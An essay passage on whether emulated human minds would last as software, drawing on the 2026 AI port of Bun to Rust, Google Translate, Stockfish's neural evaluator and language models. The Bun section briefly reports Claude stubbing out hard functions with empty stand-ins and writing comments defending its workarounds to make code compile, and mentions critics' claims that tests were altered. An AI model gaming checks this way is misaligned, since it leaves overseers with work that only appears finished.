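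Whether engineers could make such changes depends on how modular the brain is. Lemire notes that a stroke can blind someone but leave her able to walk, so at least some large functions are separable. But resentment of insults may depend on the same machinery that lets a good agent notice when a customer is getting angry. If the brain is as integrated as Hanson believes, engineers couldn't remove much without damaging the rest, so ems would stay recognisably human and be hard to improve.

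That would expose them to competition. Hanson accepts that ordinary robots might eventually do nearly every job better than ems, but he thinks this is less certain than robots outdoing humans, because ems have more ways to improve. Many of those improvements would change the brain, so the more an em relied on them to keep its job, the less it would resemble the person who was scanned.

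## Rewriting code with AI: Bun and other ports of 2025 and 2026

Old programs survive partly because rewriting them takes a lot of work. In May 2026, AI did most of the work of rewriting one large program in eleven days. If rewriting is becoming easy in general, the comparison with legacy software gives us less reason to expect emulated minds to last.

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package software written in JavaScript. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in the programming language Zig, and users now download Bun over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to move it to another language, Rust. Sumner is not a neutral witness, because the AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he did much of the work with a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5.

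Sumner wanted to switch from Zig to Rust because Bun had a lot of memory bugs. A program reserves pieces of the computer's memory as it runs and has to release each one exactly once. If it doesn't release them, it gradually fills the computer's memory, and if it releases a piece twice, it may crash. In Zig, programmers have to write the instructions for releasing memory, and Bun's programmers sometimes got them wrong. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

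Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to port it by hand, and that they couldn't fix bugs or add features in the meantime. He says he would never have done that. He decided to spend a week testing whether the new model could do it.

### How the port worked

The project was a port, although Sumner calls it a rewrite. He wanted the Rust version to behave like the Zig version and keep its architecture. Each Zig file became a Rust file that did the same job in nearly the same way.

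He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then had Claude work out how long the program needed each piece of data, so that Rust could free the memory at the right time. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first copy's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 of these automated routines during the project, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked at first, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed.

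Sumner mostly watched for recurring mistakes and changed the instructions that led to them. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The port also depended heavily on Bun's existing tests. The tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On one operating system they make almost 1.4 million checks. Claude worked through the failures, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner made the Rust code the main version.

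He says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements could be true, but any such changes would make the result somewhat less impressive.

At Anthropic's public prices, the AI work would have cost about $165,000.

### Defects and use since May

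By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust one. He says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the programmers had put a step that added a file to a list inside a check. Zig ran the step every time. Rust ran it in the version developers use for testing, but it removes checks of that kind, with everything inside them, from the version for users. In that version, the file was never added to the list.

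In another case, Claude left in a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, and more than a million checks did not detect the error. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded.

In June, Anthropic began using the Rust version in Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer. Sumner says Claude Code started slightly faster, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Outside Anthropic, Prisma found that the last Zig version could stop answering database queries after someone paused and restarted the machine it ran on. One of Prisma's engineers told Sumner that the Rust version passed the same test.

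Ordinary users had to wait longer for a stable release. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists a series of missed dates, starting with 7 July. He had moved all his work to Bun and had grown worried about it. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting for a decision, and in one month a bot had made 15,800 changes to the code while Sumner made 790.

Piirainen also doubts that Rust has made Bun's memory safe. Programmers can mark Rust code as "unsafe", which turns off some of the compiler's checks, and about 4 percent of the new code is marked this way. Sumner had already written that most of these passages are single lines that deal with older libraries in other languages. The compiler now checks the other 96 percent, which is an improvement, but a mistake in one unsafe line can still corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses.

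Sumner's team released the stable version on 20 August. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), Jarred, Ciro and colleagues say this version fixes over 2,900 issues that users had with version 1.3. The team fixed another 202 in the next two weeks, according to Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), and 166 more in the release of 10 October. These totals are hard to interpret because Bun had many bugs before the port and its programmers keep adding features. The figure of 19 regressions dates from before most users had the new version, so the final number is probably higher.

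The port also left most of Bun's architecture alone, which matters for software rot. Kelley (2026) writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner used to take on problems he was not yet equipped to solve, and that the resulting engineering was mediocre. Kelley created Zig, so he has some reason to blame the programmer rather than the language. But if he is right about the code, a faithful port has carried its bad organisation into Rust. Sumner kept the old structure so that his colleagues would recognise it, and he plans to improve it gradually.

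### Older programs

Bun was easier to port than most legacy systems would be. It was five years old, it had excellent tests, and its creator directed the port. His team has since ported a second program, which checks TypeScript code for certain kinds of error. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports that the new version passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. As with Bun, other people had already written down in detail what the program should do. AI probably did much of the porting this time too, since Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

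COBOL systems often lack such tests. Irrera (2025), in *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help*, reported for Bloomberg that companies and governments were using tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot to maintain and upgrade old systems. The tools could save a lot of time and money, but people still had to check the results because the output was sometimes fabricated. Helping a programmer understand or translate part of a system is also much easier than replacing all of it, and it is still unproven that AI can replace the core system of a bank or tax agency nearly as quickly as Bun was ported.

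A bank could make its own tests by running the old and new programs on the same night's payments and comparing every balance. That would catch most errors in common transactions. It would miss a mistake in a rule that applies only to accounts whose owner has died abroad, unless that night's payments included such an account. The bank could use years of old records, but then it would need to know which odd results were errors that someone later corrected by hand.

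Some independent evidence suggests that AI helps less with old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double the number of code changes they made. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues who hadn't started to estimate what would have happened anyway. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in codebases started since 2022. In older ones the increase was about 12 percent, which could have been due to chance.

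The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. The company was very keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers could spend on it. If those developers got little help with code from 2012, a tax agency working on assembly language from the 1960s shouldn't count on a quick result, although the models have improved since.

### Which costs have fallen

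In the earlier example, a firm could pay 300 for a rewrite that would save it 40 a year. Suppose AI cuts the price to 30. At 20 percent interest the savings are worth 200, or 100 if the rewrite has an even chance of failing, so the firm should now go ahead. Even with that risk, it should go ahead at any interest rate below about 67 percent.

Sumner's figures suggest less than a tenfold cut in cost. If his three engineers had cost $300,000 each, porting the code by hand would have cost $900,000, about five and a half times as much as using AI. The saving in time was much greater, since the port took eleven days instead of a year.

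When an attempt takes this little work, failure matters less. On 5 May, with the port already under way, Sumner said the new code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine. Few managers could accept that possibility so easily if the port had taken three people a year. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concludes that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't. He thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

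That estimate leaves out the fourteen weeks that users waited for a stable release after the eleven days of writing. The port didn't cause all of that delay, since the team also added many features, but much of the time went on testing and repairs.

Checking code hasn't become easy in the same way as writing it. The port added just over a million lines, which would take a person almost twelve days to read at one line per second without stopping. Sumner compared many passages side by side himself, but otherwise relied on the tests and on copies of Claude checking each other. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The company had mostly handed the checking over to AI, which works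 only as long as the AI reviewers catch what people would have caught.

Switching over also costs money. Suppose the firm must spend 150 to change whatever depends on the old program, but only once it has a new version that works. If each attempt has even odds of working, the firm needs two on average, which cost 60 and bring the total to 210. That is slightly more than the savings are worth at 20 percent interest, so the firm should keep the old program after all. AI could reduce some of the 150, such as the cost of rewriting the accountant's and suppliers' spreadsheets, but the accountant and suppliers would have to agree to the change and learn to work with it.

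Someone also has to pay when a new system makes mistakes. If Bun crashes, a developer can go back to the last Zig version. If a bank loses track of customers' money, it has to compensate them and answer to its regulator, and it can't shift the blame to an AI model. A bank might reasonably spend far more on proving that a new program works than on writing it.

AI can also make old systems cheaper to keep. A model that reads COBOL well, for example, makes the retiring experts less essential. Suppose AI reduces the yearly savings of a rewrite from 40 to 10. At 20 percent interest, those savings are worth 50. If the rewrite has a 50 percent chance of failing, they are worth only 25, so it isn't worth doing even at a price of 30.

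### Hanson's prediction about code that writes code

Hanson uses the term "code-cubed" for code written by other code. Evolution wrote the code in brains, brains wrote ordinary programs, and some of those programs now write more code. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson predicts that code-cubed will be more modular, less well organised and quicker to rot than code written by people.

He reasons that a programmer brings a whole, well-integrated brain to each small piece of code, which makes the piece coherent. A program made of loosely connected parts can't do the same. It also writes fast and has plenty of memory, so it can always add something new instead of reorganising what is there.

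His example is a compiler. When programmers change a program, they run the compiler again and throw away the old machine instructions rather than edit them. A reader of the post gave another example, the code that some tools generate from a database's design. Programmers regenerate that code whenever the design changes and hardly ever edit it by hand.

In both examples the generated code is hard to edit, but this doesn't matter much because people maintain the source and can regenerate the rest in seconds. Sumner did something similar during the port when he changed the instructions instead of correcting the Rust. Since May, though, the Rust code has been the source. His team and its bots edit it directly, and if it deteriorates, rerunning the process on the old Zig would lose everything they have added.

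By April 2026, AI-labelled code made up about 90 percent of the changes at He and colleagues' company, which makes the company a good place to look for early signs of trouble. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects and don't show how easy the code is to maintain. Two weeks is also far too short to see code rot.

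Other research that they summarise is mixed. Some studies found that AI tools add technical debt, and that programmers revise agent-written code more often than other code. Hanson would expect this, though people may revise code more often because AI has made changes easier. But in a controlled experiment, later developers had no more trouble extending code that people had written with AI than code they had written without it. A proper test of Hanson's prediction would compare AI-written and human-written programs of the same kind after five or ten years of changes, and very little AI-written software is that old.

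Bun fits the prediction in two respects, but neither is strong evidence. The Rust version has about 780,000 lines, compared with 535,496 in Zig. Rust may need more lines to do the same thing, and the two counts may treat comments differently. The Rust version is also more modular, with about a hundred separately compiled parts where the Zig version had one. But Sumner asked for that division because it makes the program compile faster.

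A language model may also differ from the kind of code-writer Hanson had in mind. People build a compiler part by part and can say what each part does. Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers together, and it's hard to separate what the model has learned about Zig from everything else it has learned. The model is also much smaller than the text it learns from, so it can't store all of it. If a similar shortage of space made brains well integrated, as Hanson thinks, a trained model might be well integrated too, and by his reasoning it could write fairly coherent code.

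His point about speed still applies, because a model can write a new function in less time than a person needs to look for an old one. Whether it does so depends partly on its instructions. A firm could tell its AI to spend half its effort removing duplicate code, which human programmers rarely have time to do. The code might then rot more slowly than human code, even though the AI could also make it rot faster.

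### What a port of a brain would lack

When Claude ported Bun, it had the source code, including comments in which programmers explained their choices, and tests written by people who knew what Bun was supposed to do. Nobody has source code or tests like these for a brain. Hanson compared the brain to old code that survives only as machine instructions.

However, a running em would supply part of a test. Engineers could give an em accountant an invoice and see what a good accountant does with it. They could show her a million invoices, or show the same one to a thousand copies of her in exactly the same state of mind. Employers can't do this with human accountants, who remember the last invoice and get tired. So firms would probably find it easier to test a substitute for an em than a substitute for a person.

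Judging the answers would be harder than it was for Bun. Each of Bun's checks passes or fails, but two good accountants can treat the same invoice differently, and the same em might treat it differently after an argument with a colleague. The testers would have to decide which differences matter. They might need other experienced accountants to help, which would add to the cost of checking.

They would also have to think of the right situations to test. The em who can tell from invoices that a supplier may soon go bankrupt might do this once in several years, so a test of ordinary invoices would probably miss the skill. The firm could search her past work for such cases, but it would have to recognise them, and she may never have mentioned the false alarms.

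Even a very good test shows only that a substitute is wrong, not how to fix it. When the Rust version of Bun failed a test, Claude could read the corresponding Zig code to see what the Rust should have done. If a substitute for the accountant misjudged an invoice, engineers could examine her brain and still not know how she got it right. To use her answers, they would need a way to build a working system from examples without understanding the original.

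## Learned replacements for hand-written code: Google Translate and Stockfish

Engineers can sometimes replace a system they don't understand by training a new one on examples of what it should do. They then don't have to find and rebuild each of the old rules, the labour that protects the furniture shop's program from replacement. Google made this kind of change to Google Translate, and volunteers made it to Stockfish, the chess program they develop. Both changes are well documented.

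Suppose the shop's owner wants to predict how many days a delivery will take, and she has the dates of ten thousand past deliveries. A programmer starts with a formula that multiplies the distance to the supplier by a number, called a weight. With a weight of one day per 100 kilometres, the formula predicts three days for a supplier 300 kilometres away. If that delivery took six days, a slightly larger weight would have made the error smaller. A training program therefore raises the weight a little, goes on to the next delivery, and continues until the average error stops falling.

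A neural network learns in much the same way, but it has thousands to billions of weights, arranged in layers so that it can respond to combinations of facts. With enough examples it could learn that one supplier never delivers in August, even if everyone who knew this has left the shop. Nobody could find the rule by reading the weights, because it would depend on many of them at once. A network can memorise its examples without learning anything general, so the programmer tests it on deliveries that she left out of the training.

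### Google Translate

From its launch in 2006, Google Translate used a phrase-based system. It cut a sentence into words and short phrases, looked up translations in a large table, and then applied rules to fix the endings and word order. It translated each piece mostly independently of the others, so the results often read badly. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) reports that by 2016 the system contained ten years of code by hundreds of engineers.

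The neural network that replaced it takes in the whole sentence before producing a translation. It is trained on pairs of sentences, one a human translation of the other, and training adjusts its weights to make the human translation more probable. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, used 36 million such pairs for a public English-French test. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large.

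Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the network 5.43 and human translators 5.50. For Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64. Wu and colleagues describe the overall result as a 60 percent reduction in errors, which people have often repeated, but the raters didn't count errors. The percentages match how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the network closed, which was 87 percent for English to Spanish and 60 percent for Chinese to English.

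That is still a large improvement, although the test used only 500 separate sentences for each pair of languages. The network also made new kinds of mistakes. In one example, it translated "unnerved" into French as "attracted", in a sentence about how recent events had affected foreign investors. The old system had translated the word correctly. A fluent mistake like this is harder for a reader to notice than a clumsy one. Le and Schuster (2016) warned in Google's announcement, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, that the network sometimes dropped words or got names wrong in ways no human translator would.

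Google Translate's switch to neural networks took about nine months. In February 2016, researchers at Google Brain, the company's AI group, proposed the switch to Macduff Hughes, who ran Translate, and he guessed that it would take three years. A month later they tested a network on English and French. It beat the old system by seven points on a standard measure of similarity to human translations; engineers considered a two-point gain outstanding. Hughes then stopped all work on the old system. In September, Google switched Chinese-to-English translation entirely to the network, and by November it was using networks for much of the traffic between English and eight other languages.

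Nine months understates the work, because Google Brain had been working on neural translation since 2014. The core team grew from three people to more than thirty in the spring, and Lewis-Kraus puts the eventual number of people involved at more than a hundred. They ran hundreds of experiments, and at one point a model began dropping every number it came across, for no apparent reason. They also needed 2,000 extra graphics processors for training and special chips to make the network fast enough for users. Comparing the lines of code in the two systems would make the replacement look much easier than it was, because the program that defines a network can be fairly short and the count would leave out the training data, the chips and the failed experiments.

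The old system had also learned from data, because it got its table of phrases from statistics about existing translations, so this isn't a pure case of training replacing hand-written rules. It does show that a system can be replaced despite ten years of engineering once a better method exists. Translate's quality had been improving much more slowly for four years, which could be a sign of software rot but could equally be the limit of translating phrase by phrase.

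Google's competitors didn't need to reproduce that engineering either. Willison quotes Eric Lehman, who worked at Google (and is not the Lehman of the laws of software evolution), as writing that deep learning "reset the translation game". Lehman thought it had more or less wiped out Google's past advantages, and a small startup beat Google's new translator on benchmarks. The old service did leave Google with ten years of useful text, including translations that users had contributed.

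### Stockfish's hand-written evaluator

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It can't follow every possible game to the end because there are far too many, so it has to stop somewhere and judge who is winning. Stockfish therefore has two main parts, a search and an evaluator. The search decides which moves to examine and how far ahead to look, skipping moves that a sensible opponent would never allow. The evaluator scores each position where the search stops.

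Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that programmers had written by hand. The formula used chess concepts such as how active each piece is and whether the game has reached its final phase, according to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021). The programmers tested their changes by having versions of Stockfish play each other thousands of times. The formula therefore held a lot of expert knowledge, much of it in the exact sizes of the bonuses and penalties it assigned.

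In 2018, a developer named Nasu designed a small neural network to evaluate positions in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and keep the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Other volunteers adapted it for Stockfish, but to train it they needed millions of chess positions with scores.

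### Learning from the old evaluator

They got the scores from Stockfish itself. Training a new system to reproduce the outputs of an existing one is called distillation, and the instructions that Desevac (2020), in *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)*, reposted on a chess forum explain how it worked:

1. The original Stockfish generates about ten million positions and scores each one by looking eight half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one player's turn. It uses the hand-written evaluator at the end of each line.
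2. It does the same for another million positions, which the trainer keeps for testing.
3. The network starts with random weights, and the training program adjusts them so that the network's scores get closer to Stockfish's.
4. If the error on the test positions doesn't fall, the trainer changes the settings and tries again.
5. Once the network is good enough, it replaces the hand-written evaluator in step 1, and its own scores become the examples for the next round.

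The network can play better than the hand-written evaluator because it learns from the scores a search returns, rather than from the evaluator's immediate scores. Suppose White has just won a knight but will lose the queen three moves later. The evaluator counts the extra knight and gives White a good score. The search looks ahead, finds that the queen is lost, and returns a bad score. The network is trained on the original position paired with the bad score, so after millions of examples it starts to recognise such traps without looking ahead.

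Stockfish then uses the network at the end of its usual search. If the network had learned perfectly, a search of twenty half-moves would be about as good as one of twenty-eight with the old evaluator. It learned only approximately, and Maharaj and colleagues say it takes about twice as long to run, but its more accurate evaluations more than make up for this.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (August 2020) reports a test of 60,000 fast games between the version with the network and the version with the hand-written evaluator. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is 63 percent of the points if a draw counts as half. This is a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. The network also made the search far more efficient. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) matched both versions to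 the strength of another program, Leela Chess Zero. To reach that strength, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions with the network and about 4.1 million, about fifty times as many, with the hand-written evaluator.

A hand-written evaluator doesn't have to be very good to produce useful training data. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes a Chinese chess program whose evaluator mostly added up a value for each piece based on its position on the board. A network trained on data from this evaluator was about 100 Elo points stronger.

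### Three years with both evaluators

The hand-written evaluator was still faster than the network, and a rough judgement is good enough when one side is a queen ahead. So in August 2020, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers changed Stockfish to use the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material. This looked like the survival Hanson expects, where a new technology is better on average but people keep using the old one for what it still does best.

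The arrangement lasted about three years. The developers stopped improving the hand-written evaluator but kept it for five releases, partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new inputs to the network, but none came of it. According to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old evaluator still made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, and removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points. They removed it in July 2023, and users discussed the change at the time in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023).

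Stockfish 16.1 soon removed the last of the hand-written evaluation and had a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to judge. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, removed that network too, because it had underperformed in some positions. A second evaluator for special cases had been worth keeping only while the main network was too slow or too inaccurate for them.

By the time it was removed, the hand-written evaluator was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a copy of Stockfish's documentation in *SF wiki exploration*. With that gap, it would score only about 19 percent of the points in a match. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody had worked on the old evaluator for three years, but developers also stop working on most software once they have something better.

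For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers added to the networks' training data billions of positions scored by Leela, whose networks learn from games that Leela plays against itself. Stockfish 19's training used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a Leela network. The hand-written evaluator helped train the first Stockfish networks, but its scores probably have little influence on the current ones. Leela's success also suggests that the evaluator was convenient rather than necessary, because in a game with a clear winner, a network can learn to evaluate positions from results without using the system it replaces.

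### Why the search code stayed

Stockfish's developers replaced the evaluator with a neural network but kept the search, which people still write by hand. They could do this because the evaluator was separate from the search. The search gives the evaluator a position and gets back a number, and it works whether the number comes from a formula or a network. The developers had to retune other parts of the program, but they didn't have to rewrite it.

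Replacing the search would be less attractive because a trained evaluator can't reliably check what follows from a move. Maharaj and colleagues tested this with Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem whose solution is a forced checkmate in fifteen moves. The winning line includes a sacrifice that looks like a mistake until one sees the checkmate. Stockfish 14 found the solution in about 24 minutes on an ordinary computer. Leela, which relies more on its network to choose which moves to examine, searched 60 million positions without finding it.

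When the researchers gave both programs the first move, though, Leela found the rest after examining 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million. The test also used only one puzzle, and both programs have improved a lot since 2021. But Stockfish's developers evidently still find the search worth improving, since Stockfish 18, from 2026, includes many refinements to it.

People also continue to contribute chess knowledge to the network. In Stockfish 18 they added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and in Stockfish 19 they added inputs for pairs of pawns. A network could work these out from the positions of the pieces, but it may need to be larger and slower to do so. Experts therefore still shape the new evaluator by choosing what information the network gets, while training now determines how much each input counts.

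### Payroll, banking and database indexes

Translation and chess evaluation were suited to training for similar reasons. Google had a huge number of translated sentences, and Stockfish could generate as many scored positions as needed. Engineers could measure whether a new version was better, using ratings for translation and games for chess. Small errors also did little harm. A reader can often guess what a slightly wrong translation means, and if Stockfish's evaluator is off by a tenth of a pawn, the program will usually still choose a good move.

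Payroll is different mainly because small errors matter, as they do in the IRS's tax accounts. An employer might have millions of old payslips to use as examples, and could easily check predicted payslips against the real ones. But the existing program already applies the rules exactly and costs very little to run, so a network would have to be perfect just to be as good.

The rules also change on particular dates. If the government raises a tax rate from 1 April, a programmer can change one number in March. There would be no payslips at the new rate to train a network on, so someone would have to create them, probably by writing a program that calculates the tax correctly, and that program could do the payroll itself.

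An employer may also have to explain a payslip. An accountant can follow the calculation in ordinary code and show the employee or an auditor which rule produced each deduction, but with a network she can show only that its answers have usually been right. Some chess players disliked this opacity even in Stockfish. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user called the network a "blackbox" and regretted losing an evaluator that people could adjust to change the program's style. The chess players lost some enjoyment, but a bank that couldn't explain why it had charged a customer would have a more serious problem.

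Rare cases are a further difficulty. Suppose someone trained a network on the furniture shop's old invoices. The school district gets a 7 percent discount and has bought desks and tables but never a sofa. The network might learn to take 6.8 percent off a desk, and nobody could predict what it would do when the district ordered a sofa. The old program would take exactly 7 percent off both.

Trained models can sometimes be used even where a program's answers must be exact, as in database indexes. A program uses an index to find where a record is stored, much as a reader uses the index of a book to find a page. A traditional index narrows the search in steps. If each step picks one of a hundred branches, three steps are enough to find one record among a million. Researchers have built alternatives in which a trained model predicts roughly where the record is and ordinary code searches nearby.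 If the model is never wrong by more than 100 places, the code only has to search about 200 records, and it always finds the right one.

These learned indexes can be faster and smaller, but they haven't displaced traditional indexes in ordinary databases. Traditional indexes are already very fast, so there is less to gain than in translation. Adding and deleting records also shifts the positions the model has learned, so the database has to correct or retrain it. Database engineers may reasonably prefer a design whose worst-case performance they know.

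Banks can also combine the two approaches. A trained model can flag possibly fraudulent payments, where an occasional false alarm is acceptable, while hand-written code moves the money. A bank that wants to get rid of old COBOL would probably gain more from an AI that rewrites it as code people can read and test than from a neural network that imitates it.

### Exactness and emulated minds

The need for exact answers protects a payroll program from being replaced by a learned system, but it would protect brain software much less, since firms already tolerate some mistakes from accountants. An em accountant can explain her decisions, unlike a chess network, but nobody can check her explanation against what happened in her brain. Much of her work is also closer to translation than to payroll, because it relies more on judgement than on exact rules.

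A firm could even use her as Stockfish's developers used the old evaluator, giving her an hour to investigate each invoice and training a network to predict her conclusion immediately. Ten million examples, as many as in the first round of Stockfish's training, would take ten million hours, or about 5,000 working years. If the economy employed a million copies of her, that would be half a percent of their work for one year. The network might need many more examples, since an invoice can raise a much wider range of questions than a chess position. Even a hundred times as many would take the copies only half a year.

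Brain software would be safer from replacement in jobs where there are few examples to learn from and nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good. An em who decides which towns a delivery company should serve might make only a few dozen such decisions in her career. Copies of her could make thousands more about imaginary towns, and a network could learn to imitate those decisions. But the company could only find out whether the decisions were good by opening depots and waiting to see which made money.

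## Language models and the competence of human brains

A delivery company makes too few decisions about which towns to serve for anyone to train a network on them alone. But people have written a great deal about towns, vans, customers and failed businesses, and a language model learns from writing of every kind before anyone gives it a particular job. This makes it a more serious rival to brain software than the networks inside Google Translate or Stockfish.

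### Training instead of rewriting

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict each word in an enormous amount of text from the words before it. Knowledge helps with this, since it is easier to predict what an accountant writes after a strange invoice if you know what is strange about it.

In the second stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A test or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that led to good scores more likely. The model can therefore become better at a task than the people whose writing it learned from, much as Stockfish's networks became better than the evaluator used to train the first of them.

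If training a model works for most jobs, Hanson's comparison with legacy software should use the difficulty of training one, not the difficulty of rewriting a brain. Engineers would have to discover how a brain works to rewrite it, which could take centuries. To train a model to do accounting, they need records, computers and some way to score its attempts, but they don't need to know how a good accountant recognises a dishonest supplier.

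One language model can also do many jobs. In the earlier example, it was worth spending up to 5 million to replace a million copies of one em accountant, and ems were safer if their jobs were too varied for any single substitute. But suppose a language model could replace the ems in two hundred occupations, each with a million copies, and save 1 a year per copy. At 20 percent interest, it would be worth spending up to a billion to develop that model, so the variety of jobs would give ems little protection.

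The model might also need much less hardware than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a human emulation would take at least a petabyte of memory and ten billion billion operations per second. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit in a terabyte. It would do roughly two operations per weight for each word, so writing fifty words a second would take a hundred trillion operations per second, a hundred-thousandth as many as the emulation. This comparison somewhat understates the computation the model needs, because it may have to write thousands of words of working to reach a conclusion that a person reaches at a glance. The gap could also narrow if engineers learned to emulate brains in less detail.

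But hardware matters a lot in Hanson's scenario. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* explains that competition between copies would push an em's wages down to about the cost of renting the computer she runs on. She couldn't accept less than that, so a rival that could do her job on a small fraction of the hardware would undercut her.

### Emulations as teachers

Ems could make it easier to train their own replacements. Language models learn mainly from what people happened to write down, but engineers could fill the gaps by asking an em anything, as often as they liked.

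They could also look inside her. They could save the accountant's state just before she rejects an invoice and run a thousand copies from that moment. They might show some copies the invoice without the supplier's address and silence a small group of brain cells in others. If a copy then accepted the invoice, they would have learned something about how she decides. Slate Star Codex expects ems to speed up brain science for this reason. Researchers today can't easily experiment on a living brain without killing the person, and the law wouldn't let them. With ems, they could run controlled trials on thousands of copies and reload any copy that died.

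A network trained only on the accountant's answers learns that she rejected the invoice. If its training also included a record of her brain activity, it might learn what she noticed first. Engineers couldn't keep a complete record, though, because one byte per neuron every millisecond would come to 86 terabytes a second, or about 310 petabytes an hour. They would have to choose which cells to record, so they would need some idea of which ones matter.

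The accountant might well refuse to help. But a firm needs only one good accountant who agrees, because it can copy her. Slate Star Codex similarly argues that employers in an em economy could copy the 1 percent of people who didn't mind other things that most would find horrifying.

Hanson expects research on ems to extend the influence of brains, but the same research would also help anyone trying to do an em's job without emulating a brain. Ems might therefore lose their jobs sooner if they were better research subjects.

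### What text leaves out

Defenders of brain software can reply that text records what brains produce but not the machinery that produces it. Much of that machinery is very old. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rather than clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Different species of deer mouse dig different kinds of burrow, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents.

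People inherit abilities too. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes newborns who can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, and eight-month-olds who learned abstract rules from two minutes of a made-up language. Nobody knows how much of this inherited ability is specific to language. Few people could write down how they do these things, because they never had to work it out.

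Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", supported by much older knowledge of how to see and move. On this view, a model trained on text acquires reasoning without that older knowledge. Zador expected the older knowledge to be the hard part. He wrote that AI couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and that human intelligence might be only a small step away once a machine could match a mouse.

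Events have gone in the opposite order. Language models now write and reason much better than four-year-olds, though no one has built an artificial mouse. So either written work doesn't need most of the brain's older machinery, or training finds some substitute for it. Physical jobs may still need that machinery, including loading a dishwasher, one of Zador's examples.

A model also doesn't need a description of the accountant's method if it can learn from the same facts as she did. Thousands of firms have gone bankrupt and left invoices behind, and a model could learn the warning signs from those. The gap is more serious where nobody recorded the facts, as when a good salesman realises mid-conversation that a customer has stopped listening.

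### The size of the genome

If an em is worth keeping for its evolved machinery, it matters how much of that machinery AI developers would have to rediscover. Zador gives a way to estimate an upper limit from the size of the human genome, which has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte.

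Zador assumes that the brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> connections. It takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, to say which neuron a connection leads to, so a list of all the connections would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits. The genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold that list. (Zador calls this at least six orders of magnitude, which is slightly more than his figures give.) A roundworm's genome could list all of the worm's roughly 7,000 connections, but a mammal's genome has to contain rules for growing the wiring instead. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

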